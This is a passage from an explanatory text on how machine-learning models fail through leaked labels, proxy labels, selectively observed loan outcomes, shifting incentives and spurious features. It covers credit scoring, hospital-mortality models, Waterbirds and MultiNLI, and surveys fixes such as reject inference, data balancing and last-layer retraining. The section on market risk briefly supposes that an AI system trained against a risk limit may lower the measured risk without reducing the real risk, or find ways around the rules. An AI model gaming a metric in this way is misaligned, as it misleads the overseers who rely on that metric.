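A system can also fail when the label is accurate but one of the inputs records a consequence of the outcome, a problem called *label leakage*. For example, a bank might train a model to predict loan defaults using a field that records whether the customer was referred to debt collectors. The field predicts the label almost perfectly in old records, but it is empty when a new customer applies.

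Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, demonstrated the problem in models that predict hospital deaths. Using records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, they trained three kinds of model to predict death from diagnosis codes alone. Coders finalise these codes only after a patient leaves hospital or dies. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the models gave the higher risk to the one who died about 97% of the time. They outperformed published models that used many more kinds of data from the same hospital.

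The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. A model that relies on a code for brain death cannot warn a doctor in time. Some leaks are harder to recognise, such as a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in importance in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

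They also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from the same stay, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The usual test on held-out data fails to detect this error too.

To avoid leakage, designers need to set the moment of prediction and use only information that the system had stored by then. The date attached to a piece of information can be earlier than the date it was stored. For example, coders add the flag that marks a condition as present on admission only after they have assigned the condition's code.

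### Comparing candidate labels

Designers can look for label bias by training models on several labels and comparing them. The first step is to state the concept without reference to the available data. The 2021 playbook recommends asking what decision the prediction will inform. In one emergency department, nurses ranked patients with an index that combined their judgement of urgency with a forecast of the resources each patient would use. The decision was whom to assess quickly, so the concept was a condition that could not safely wait. Missed cases were the errors to watch, because a missed emergency can be fatal while a quick assessment takes few resources.

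The next step is to list candidate labels. For the emergency department, physicians and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and a team then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. Judged by these labels, the existing index identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. Spelling out the concept can also expose a mismatch between the concept and the label before training. For example, a clinic may want to predict which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its records count everyone who missed one, including those who had no transport.

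The designers then train a model on each label, keeping the examples, inputs and training method the same, and test each model against all the labels. They should also compare populations. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a chart plotting the model's score against a candidate measure of the concept, with a separate line for each population. If the lines separate, people from different populations have different needs at the same score.

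Overall agreement between labels is weak evidence that they are interchangeable. In the health-care comparison, the best and worst models for each outcome differed by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the share of Black patients varied by 12.6 points. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

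Developers can compare labels before a full training run. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool for comparing labels on small samples. Its developers applied it to the same three labels with a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. But a divergence shows only that at least one label is wrong for some population. To decide which one, developers need to know how the labels came about, for example that some patients receive less care than they need.

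### If every label is a proxy

One objection to this procedure is that it only compares one proxy with another. The count of chronic conditions, used to measure health, is also biased, because doctors can diagnose only patients who come in. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) grants that in a broad sense all supervised learning uses proxies, since a measurement is never identical to the thing measured. Loan default and the rewards used to train game-playing agents are proxies in this sense too.

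Proxies still differ in how badly they err, and comparing them is informative when their errors have different causes. Cost depends on access, insurance and doctors' decisions. A blood test also depends on access, but much less on what happens after the patient arrives. When several such measures show the same disparity, as they did in the health-care study, an error that affects only one of them is unlikely to explain it.

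Designers can also combine proxies. If label $k$ has error $e_k$ and weight $\alpha_k$, and the weights sum to one, the combined error is $\sum_k \alpha_k e_k$. Suppose the hospital in the nursing example also has doctors' estimates of need, which are one hour too low for rural patients and correct on average in town. Averaging the two labels reduces the rural error from five hours to three. The system then predicts 9 hours for a severely ill rural patient and 8 for a moderately ill patient in town, which restores the correct order. If the doctors' estimates for rural patients were also five hours too low, the error would still be five hours after averaging.

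*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes two ways to use several labels. Designers can combine the labels and train one model, or train a model on each label and combine the predictions. For linear models, both methods give the same results. Either way, the designers have to choose the weights, and different weights can put different people above the cutoff for a programme with limited places. Part of that choice depends on what the programme is for, which nobody can decide by measurement.

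Even a label that measures the right kind of thing can fail to match the concept. A hospital may want to know how ill a patient would become without extra help, but its records show how ill patients became with whatever help they received. A patient who stayed well because of early treatment will look like one who never needed it. For this reason, *Target specification bias* concludes that better labels alone cannot fully solve the problem.

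It also matters why the concept is missing from the records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates concepts that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are expensive to measure, such as health needs. When a concept is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it directly in a small subset of people. Even a subset too small for training can help designers choose the inputs. For example, if a hospital assessed a few hundred patients in person, including some who rarely see a doctor, it could check for an error that all the labels in its records share.

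## Financial risk: what a model learns from past loans and prices

Credit scoring combines a proxy label with spurious features, and its data depend on decisions the lender itself made earlier. Before approving a loan, a lender estimates the *probability of default*, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay within a set period. Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring*, describe a formula from 1941 that gave applicants points for age, occupation and bank accounts, and gave women more points than men. Modern models do much the same but learn the points from past loans. The usual benchmark is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features into a score $z$ and converts it into a probability:

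$$P(\text{default} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The lender can then reject applicants above some threshold or charge them more interest.

### When a loan counts as defaulted

Whether a loan is labeled a default depends on how late a payment has to be and how long the lender waits. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, counted a mortgage as defaulted if, in its first 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the debt or began foreclosure. Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, used a 60-day threshold for late payment. In the public datasets that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, the share of bad loans or customers ranges from 6.7% to 30%.

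Sometimes the available data determine the period over which defaults are counted. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) counts only defaults within 24 months because the FICO score, a common US summary of a person's credit history, predicts repayment trouble over two years. The score's ability to predict mortgage defaults falls by about 25% over three to five years, and mortgages usually last much longer than that.

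None of these definitions measures inability to repay. A borrower who skips meals or borrows from relatives to make the payments counts as a success, and so does one whose savings run out in month 25. Some people who could pay count as defaulters because they walked away from a house worth less than the loan. Rising house prices also hide borrowers' difficulties, since someone who can't keep up can sell the house or borrow more against it. The same debt burden may lead to default only when prices fall, so the error in the label changes over time.

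### Labels only for the people who got loans

Suppose 400 people without a steady income apply to a lender. It accepts the 40 with visible savings, and two of them (5%) default. If the lender had accepted everyone, 100 (25%) would have defaulted.

| Applicants without a steady income | Number | Would default | Loans made | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible savings | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
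| No visible savings | 360 | 98 | 0 | none |
| All | 400 | 100 | 40 | 2 |

The problem of *selective labels* arises when an outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. If 8% of a lender's borrowers with a steady income default, and a smaller share of those without one do, a model trained on the lender's records will treat the lack of a steady income as a sign of safety.

The model learns $P(\text{default} \mid x, \text{accepted})$, but the lender needs $P(\text{default} \mid x)$ for everyone who applies. The two are equal if, among applicants with the same recorded features $x$, the lender's choice was unrelated to who would default. That condition fails if a loan officer considered applicants' savings but never entered them in the database. Even if the database includes savings, it has no loans to people with neither savings nor a steady income, so the model has to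 extrapolate from borrowers who had at least one.

Lenders rarely find out how much their loan records understate the risk of lending to all applicants. Kreditech, a German lender, is an exception because it made 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the 39,579 applicants whom the company accepted in the usual way. The company rejected another 18,047. If the unscored borrowers resembled the whole pool of applicants, the rejected ones would have defaulted at about 3.2 times the rate of the accepted ones. The lender's usual records understate the risk because its screening filtered out riskier applicants.

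Errors of this kind may correct themselves. A lender that trusted the 5% figure would accept more people without a steady income, lose money and collect better data. But when a model wrongly treats a group as risky, the lender rejects people in that group and never learns whether they would have repaid. *Tackling Credit Fairness and Missed Business Opportunities with Reject Inference* (Mirpourian, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which a mistaken rejection damages an applicant's credit history and makes the next rejection more likely.

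### Estimating the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. In the simplest version, the lender labels the rejected applicants with the model trained on accepted loans, then retrains it on both groups. In the example, the model would assign a 5% risk to the 360 rejected applicants, and the estimate for all 400 would remain 5% because the added labels contain no new information.

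To improve on this, the lender needs an assumption from outside its loan records. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* assumes that defaults are more common among rejected applicants than among accepted ones, which is true if the old scoring did better than chance. The assumption doesn't specify how much more common they are, so the overall default rate in the example could be anything between 5% and 90.5%.

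Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, inferred labels for only some of the rejected applications and still found that reject inference had "modest potential". Correcting the evaluation of models helped more than correcting their training. Profit rose by about 8% when they used a Bayesian evaluation method, which allows for the missing outcomes, to choose the share of applicants to accept. The example suggests why, since a lender that knows its 5% figure describes only savers has a reason not to expand lending based on it, even without knowing the true rate.

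*Propensity weighting* uses only the accepted loans but counts each one $1/e(x)$ times, where $e(x)$ is the probability that the lender accepts an applicant with features $x$. Suppose the database records savings, and the lender had also accepted one in ten of the applicants without savings, or 36 borrowers. About ten of them would default. Each of these defaults counts ten times, and the two defaults among savers count once each, so the estimate is $2 + 10 \times 10 = 102$ defaults among 400 applicants, close to the true 100.

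Mirpourian sets out two conditions for a related technique, which matches accepted applicants with rejected ones who had a similar chance of acceptance. Weighting needs both of them:

- The data have to include everything relevant that influenced the decision. If a loan officer had picked the 36 because they seemed dependable, and only three defaulted, the estimate would fall to 32 defaults, or 8%.
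- Accepted and rejected applicants have to overlap. If the lender never accepts anyone without savings, their probability of acceptance is zero and no weight can make up for their absence.

A lender can meet both conditions by accepting some applicants at random, but it has to pay for the bad loans. If it accepted 40 of the 360 at random, about 11 would default. The estimated default rate would be about 27%, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out 5%, but not to set an interest rate. The lender still has to assume that later applicants will resemble the ones in the trial. Random acceptance also provides no information about people who never apply, who may include many people without a bank account.

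### Features that stand in for protected traits

Laws in many countries forbid lenders to base decisions on traits such as race or sex, but deleting the column does not delete the information. Suppose that members of one population default 10 percentage points more often than their neighbours in every postcode, perhaps because they have less family wealth to fall back on. They make up 80% of the residents of postcode A and 20% of those of postcode B. A model that has the postcode but not the trait will predict a default rate 6 points higher in A, even though location has no effect of its own. More generally, suppose that risk rises by $\beta$ with a feature and by $\gamma$ with the trait, and that the trait rises on average by $\delta$ with the feature. A linear model without the trait will give the feature the weight

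$$\beta + \gamma\delta$$

The second term is the part due to the feature acting as a proxy for the trait. In the example, it is $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ points and applies to everyone in postcode A, whichever population they belong to.

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) looked for such stand-ins in a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. They trained models to predict default in twelve configurations, and by standard fairness measures the models treated men and women almost alike. They then trained other models to predict gender from the remaining columns, and the best reached an AUC of 0.65. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Age was the most informative column, followed by marital status. The most informative financial columns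 were the credit limit and the latest bill.

Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models are biased in a way ordinary fairness audits miss, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. An AUC of 0.65 means gender is only partly recoverable, and the models performed worse without age and marital status. A default model may not use all the information in its inputs, and the fairness measures showed little difference in its decisions. The default models were right 76–78% of the time, about as often as a rule that always predicts repayment, although the researchers balanced the two classes in training, which can lower accuracy. The data come from one country in 2005, and credit limits may reveal more or less about gender elsewhere.

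Differences in decisions were larger in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), an unreviewed preprint that used 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. It reports a *disparate-impact ratio*, which divides the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged population by the rate for everyone else. Logistic regression without protected traits as inputs had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67. A neural network had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a lower ratio, 0.58. Reweighting the training examples raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only about 0.011. The ratios are uncertain because the lender did not record ethnicity and the preprint infers it from surnames and postcodes.

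A better predictor can widen such gaps without identifying anyone's race or sex. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) separate two possible causes. A model may infer an excluded trait from a combination of other features, or it may fit the relation between permitted features and default more closely. In the second case, if defaults rise steeply below a certain income, a flexible model will capture that rise, and a population with more people on low incomes will face higher interest rates even if the model has learned nothing about who belongs to it. Using US mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. They attributed the wider gap in interest rates mainly to the closer fit, which removing proxies would not change.

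### Causal correction of alternative data

Lenders want to use *alternative data* (records outside the ordinary credit file) because some applicants have almost no file. Lam cites research linking default to anonymous email addresses, purchases of cigarettes or processed meat, and words such as "promise" in an application. Such data can easily be a proxy for race.

Lam's proposal is to include race in training and neutralise it afterwards. A model that has both the feature and the trait can give each its own weight, so the feature keeps only $\beta$. When the lender scores applicants, it enters the same race for all of them:

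$$P(\text{default} \mid x,\ \text{race} = \text{White})$$

In the postcode example, the six-point difference disappears. Before training, the designers have to sort the features by how they affect creditworthiness. They keep direct measures of finances, such as cash flow, and drop features that have no effect on creditworthiness, such as names or taste in music. They apply the correction to features such as postcode and education, which affect a person's finances but are also correlated with race.

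Like propensity weighting, the method needs overlap. Very few White students attend historically Black colleges, so a model can't separate the effect of attending one from the effect of race, and Lam would remove those values. In a test on a survey of US mortgage borrowers, Lam compared the method with a model that left out race and the 89 of 1,012 features most correlated with being Black. Leaving them out made predictions clearly less accurate than using all the features, and the causal method recovered most of the lost accuracy.

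The most immediate objection to the correction is legal. Lam notes that US rules, as of 2024, may forbid lenders to consider race in any part of a credit decision, even to prevent discrimination. The correction also removes only the influence of race, and Lam acknowledges that other hidden causes can still distort the weight a model gives to a postcode. Entering "White" for everyone can also create an error. In the postcode example, it would understate one population's risk by 10 points, and the lender would have to absorb the loss or spread it over all borrowers. The survey covers only people who obtained a mortgage, so it can't show how the method would work for the applicants it is meant to help.

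### When lenders changed and the model did not

In the savings example, the 5% default rate would hold as long as a loan officer kept checking savings. If the lender relied on the model and stopped checking, new borrowers without a steady income would default at 25%, although they would look the same in the database. Rajan and colleagues argue that something similar happened with US subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records.

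*Securitisation* is the sale of loans in bundles to investors. Investors saw *hard information* about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. They could not verify *soft information*, such as a loan officer's judgement that an applicant might soon lose their job. Lenders have a reason to collect soft information about loans they keep, because they bear the loss if the borrower defaults. When they sell a loan, they can't charge more for information the buyer can't check. Lenders securitised about 30% of subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Credit scores and loan size relative to house value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using anything else.

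Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The table shows the same gap for the next two years.

| Model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Fitted to all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
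| Fitted to all earlier years, with house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

The model in the last row was given the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known in advance. Falling prices therefore explain much of the error, but not all. They also can't explain why the original model predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001–2004, when prices were still rising.

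Other comparisons point to the loss of soft information. From 2003 onwards, errors were larger for loans with little documentation of income, for which an officer's own enquiries would have mattered most. When the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000 from earlier ones, the average error was close to zero. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) put more weight on lenders' incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported features even when the unreported ones were worse. They present the failure as a case of the *Lucas critique*, which holds that a relation estimated from past behaviour can stop holding when incentives change that behaviour.

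Default models also fail without a boom in securitisation. Kiefer and Mayock studied US mortgages of all credit qualities made between 2004 and 2016. Both logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, quickly became inaccurate on loans from periods outside the training data, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failure to changes in how the facts on an application relate to later events that trigger default. For example, households' expectations about house prices were roughly right in 2003–2006 but badly wrong from 2007 onwards.

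Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years made logistic regression more stable but barely helped the random forest. Kiefer and Mayock's results make securitisation unconvincing as a general explanation, but those results don't account for the larger errors on poorly documented loans during the boom. Lenders' weaker screening was probably one of several changes that the models did not capture.

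### Measured and actual market risk

Rajan and colleagues warn that lenders' behaviour can undermine regulations based on default models. The economist Jon Danielsson similarly argued in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) that a model of market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, breaks down once regulators use it to set rules. A system trained to keep measured risk low may then lower the measurement without reducing the actual risk.

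A common measure of financial risk is *value at risk*. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only 1% of days. Suppose a hypothetical trading strategy earns $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $100 million on the other 0.5%. It has no value at risk at the 99% level, because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days, and it averages a profit of about $0.5 million a day. A system trained to maximise profit within a limit on value at risk would use this strategy as much as it could. The records may not show any losses, since about 29% of 250-day histories would include no losing day.

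Danielsson also argues that market participants create much of the risk themselves. Suppose a bank has to keep its value at risk no higher than $2.33 million. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the bank can hold $200 million in shares. If the standard deviation rises to 2%, it can hold only $50 million and has to sell the rest. When many banks follow the same rule, their sales push prices down and increase measured risk, which forces further sales. Banks can therefore build up large holdings in calm markets, and these holdings make a later fall worse.

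In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann applied this reasoning to AI. They expect AI to help with routine risk management but think using it against system-wide crises is more dangerous. Such crises are rare and differ from one another, so past data provide little to learn from. A capable system may also find ways around the rules.

A better risk measure can address part of this criticism. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss over a fixed percentage of days, such as the worst 2.5%. For the invented strategy, that average is about $19 million, which reveals the danger as long as the data include a large loss. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted expected shortfall for market risk and requires banks to calibrate it to a period of stress. This makes the limit less likely to loosen in calm years.

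It is harder to tell how serious the selling spiral is. Pension funds and other investors without such limits can buy when banks sell, and banks that use different models may not all sell at once. The danger depends on how much of the market responds to the same measure, which a bank can't learn from its own price records. There have also been too few crises to run a test like the one Rajan and colleagues ran on successive years of mortgages.

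## Choosing the examples

A lender that accepts some applicants at random changes which loans its next model will learn from. Designers in other fields can also choose their training examples, usually at less expense, and their choice can create a shortcut as easily as remove one. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with breast MRI scans in *SpurBreast*. They took images with a tumour only from scanners with a 1.5-tesla magnet, and images without a tumour only from 3-tesla scanners. A standard image network trained on this selection scored 99% on validation images chosen in the same way, but 52% on images from randomly chosen patients. The same type of network scored 77–82% on the random patients when its training data was randomly sampled.

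The network could detect a difference between the two kinds of scan that people can't see. When the team tied the label to patients' ethnicity instead, test accuracy fell only to 72%, probably because ethnicity is harder to detect from a scan.

### Reworking the loan table

The system learned the broker rule rather than the burden rule because only 50 of the bank's 1,000 loans contradicted the broker rule. The bank can change that proportion in several ways.

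| Change to the records | Loans | Broker rule correct | Burden rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Keep 25 loans per group | 100 | 50% | 90% |
| Count each counterexample 19 times | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| Add 56 counterexamples | 1,056 | just under 90% | 90% |
| Drop every loan the broker rule gets right | 50 | 0% | 90% |

Keeping 25 loans per group makes the channel useless as a predictor, but the bank has to discard 900 of its 1,000 loans. The standard error of the burden rule's measured accuracy then rises from about one percentage point to about three. For a model with dozens of inputs, 100 loans would be far too few.

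Weighting keeps all the loans and multiplies the loss on each counterexample by 19, so that the small groups count as much as the large ones. A weight slightly above 2.1 would be enough to change the best predictor's decisions, because the odds in favour of the channel were 2.1 to 1. But weighting makes the result depend heavily on 50 loans, and a clerical error in one of them counts 19 times. A standard formula for weighted samples divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the weighted records are about as informative as 190 unweighted loans.

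Collecting 56 more counterexamples, split evenly between the two small groups, leaves the broker rule correct on 950 of 1,056 loans. The best predictor then follows the debt reading whenever the two facts disagree. The even split matters because if all 56 were repaid loans from brokers, the broker rule would have the same average accuracy, but the best predictor would still accept every direct applicant, including those who default. Only one in 20 of the bank's loans is a counterexample, so the bank would have to search about 1,120 new files to find 56, or make the loans itself and lose money on 28 of them.

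Filtering removes examples that the shortcut classifies correctly. If the bank removed all 950 of them, every remaining broker loan would be one that was repaid and every remaining direct loan one that defaulted, so the reverse of the broker rule would be 100% correct. Filtering therefore has to stop when the groups are roughly balanced.

All these methods reduce accuracy at the old branches, where the channel still predicts default. They also require the bank to know that the channel is the problem, which may take an audit. Balancing the outcomes alone would change nothing, since the records already contain 500 defaults and 500 repaid loans.

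### Balancing Waterbirds

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods on this and three other datasets. Dropping images at random until each group had 56 left only 224 of the 4,795. (The paper lists the group sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped, but Sagawa and colleagues identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.) Worst-group accuracy after dropping was still 89.1%, against 87.6% for weighting and 85.5% for ordinary training. Averaged over the four datasets, the figures were 78.8%, 78.4% and 73.5%. Dropping also cut the time for a typical pass through the data from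 39 minutes to 5.

The result for ordinary training is much higher than the 60.0% Sagawa and colleagues reported. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, then used validation images with group labels to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 points for dropping examples, averaged over the datasets. Using group labels only to choose between models therefore raised worst-group accuracy by more than the 5.3 points gained by dropping examples from the training set.

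Weighting loses its effect when training continues for a long time. The loss on a correctly classified example shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, so multiplying it by 19 is equivalent to lowering the margin $m$ by

$$\log 19 \approx 2.9$$

This makes a large difference early in training, but a network that can fit every example keeps increasing its margins, so a fixed difference of 2.9 matters less and less. For logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate, mathematicians have proved that training without a penalty on large weights ends at the same boundary whatever importance each example is given. Dropping an example removes its influence on the boundary. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping, weighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average and dropping lost 1.5.

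*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why dropping data can help. It analyses a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so a few extreme examples determine its position. If extreme values are fairly common, a large group will contain more of them than a small one and can push the boundary towards the small group. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, cutting the groups to equal size lowers the worst-group error.

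Designers without group labels for training can try to infer which examples are counterexamples. *Just Train Twice*, one of the methods Idrissi and colleagues tested, trains a network briefly, then trains a second network on data in which the examples the first got wrong appear many times. Worst-group accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds (from 85.5% to 85.6%) but rose from 61.3% to 67.8% on CivilComments. The method assumes that the first network relies on the shortcut. If the bank's first model relied on the debt reading instead, its mistakes would be the 100 loans with wrong readings, and repeating them would train the second model to rely less on the debt burden.

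### Retraining only the last layer

Another method takes much less computation and leaves most of the network unchanged. ResNet-50, the image network used in these experiments, converts a picture into 2,048 numbers, its learned features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer, and trained a new one on about 500 held-out images, with equal numbers from each group.

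Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced selection of the original training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%, so most of the improvement did not require new images.

This suggests that the network already represented the birds, because the new layer could only change how much each existing feature counted. The balanced images were too few to teach a network what a waterbird looks like. Training all the layers from scratch on these images gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%.

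A second experiment supports the same conclusion without any retraining. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. An ordinary network's accuracy in its worst group rose from 73.8% on the original images to 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained with no counterexamples rose from 38.4% to 94%. The network's score for a full picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background shown separately, so the two sets of features were largely independent until the last layer combined them.

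On Waterbirds, however, much of the network's ability to recognize birds came from earlier training on ImageNet. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of only 6.9%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 53.9%. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. Earlier training made less difference on CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images.

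Successful retraining also doesn't prove that a network learned the intended feature from the training data. In another test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress, the intended feature, in the bottom half. The researchers trained a network on the digits alone, then retrained its last layer on the full pictures. It distinguished coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, though it had seen no clothing before the retraining. A network trained on full pictures in which the digit always matched the clothing did about equally well after retraining. But when the digit matched in 95% or 99% of the pictures, the retrained networks did better than the digits-only network, which is evidence that a few counterexamples had helped them learn about the clothing.

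### Annotation artefacts

Some spurious features come from the way people produce the data. MultiNLI is a dataset for testing whether models understand how two sentences relate. To build it, workers read one sentence, the premise, and wrote a second, the hypothesis, that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add a word such as "no" or "never". In the training data, 76% of pairs with such a word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. This is an *annotation artefact*, a pattern that the people who wrote or labelled the examples introduced by accident.

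The artefacts come from the collection procedure, in which workers received the label first and wrote the text to fit it. As with the bank's loans, more data collected the same way would not help. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that a model given only the hypotheses from SNLI, an earlier dataset of the same kind, chose the right label 69% of the time. Without the premises, it should have done no better than guessing among the three labels, which would be right about a third of the time.

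Balancing helps little on MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy was 67.6% with ordinary training, 68.9% with dropping examples and 69.6% with weighting them, while training on the worst group's loss reached 78.0%. Only about 7% of the pairs contain one of the listed negation words in the hypothesis, and reducing all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves just 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the harm from losing so much data cancels the benefit of balancing. Balancing for negation also leaves any other artefacts in place.

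### Editing the examples

Designers can also make counterexamples by editing existing examples so that only the intended concept changes. For the 2019 study, editors revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to change each pair's label. When they changed only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with two labels, so a model couldn't find the answer in the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 69% to 44% after it was retrained on both the original and edited pairs.

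Models that read both sentences gave these results:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

A model trained on the mixed set did better on edited pairs than one trained on 60 times as many original pairs, but much worse on original pairs. The comparison on edited pairs somewhat favours the mixed set, because the training and test pairs were edited in the same way. A model could therefore improve by learning the editors' habits.

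*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains that the benefit on other text can be small because text often contains several features that legitimately indicate the label, and editors may change only a few of them. Suppose 100 film reviews each contain a verdict ("loved" or "hated") and a description ("gripping" or "dull"), both of which always agree with the label. An editor reverses each review by changing only the verdict. Across the 200 original and edited reviews, the verdict always matches the label, but the description matches only half the time. A model trained on them learns to ignore the description as if it were spurious, so it will struggle with a review that calls a film dull without saying that the writer hated it.

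More extensive edits can change more of the relevant features. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. Adding these rewrites to the training data improved sentiment classification on both the same kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings the rewrites worked better than human edits. But a freer rewrite may also change features that should have stayed the same, which makes it less clear which difference accounts for the new label.

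Editing works only when someone can determine the correct label of the edited example. A reader can label a rewritten review, but nobody knows whether a past borrower would have repaid with half the debt. The bank could instead copy each loan, switch the copy's channel between broker and direct, and keep the outcome the same. This would reduce the broker rule's accuracy to 50% without discarding any loans, but it assumes that the channel has no effect on repayment.

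Replacing the background of a Waterbirds image leaves its label correct, since the bird's species does not change. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced enough backgrounds to balance the training set, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training rose from 73.8% to 91.9%.

### Filtering skin images with coloured patches

The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin lesion photographs used to train cancer classifiers, includes some photographs with coloured calibration patches beside the lesion. In the images used for these studies, the patches appear only with benign lesions, so a classifier can learn that a patch means no cancer. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, tried to correct this by leaving images with patches out of a training set.

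The researchers first trained a vision-language model to describe images in short phrases. It produced phrases such as "green circular patch" for the skin images without being told to look for patches. The researchers then used records of which images came from the patched collection to select the ten groups of phrases that best identified that collection. They removed the 6,463 images flagged by these phrases. Of those images, 95.5% came from the patched collection, and the filter caught 83.4% of that collection.

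The classifier was a linear probe, a single layer trained on scores for how well each phrase matches an image. To test it, the researchers inserted patches into images of malignant lesions that the probe had classified correctly. Before filtering, the patches changed 74.9% of these answers to "benign". After the researchers filtered the data and retrained the probe, the figure was 59.9%.

Xiang and colleagues do not explain why so many errors remained, but one possible reason is that a patch still predicted "benign" perfectly after filtering. If the filter caught 83.4% of the patched images, about 1,200 stayed in the training set, all of them benign. Filtering made patches rarer but added no malignant lesions with patches. The equivalent in the loan table would be removing most of the typical loans from a set that had no counterexamples.

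Removing every patched image might not have been enough either. The probe would then have had no training images showing how to treat a patch, so its response would have depended on whatever else it had learned. The researchers retrained only the probe, not the image model that produces the scores, so a patch can still raise the scores for phrases about colour or round shapes, which the probe may use for legitimate reasons.

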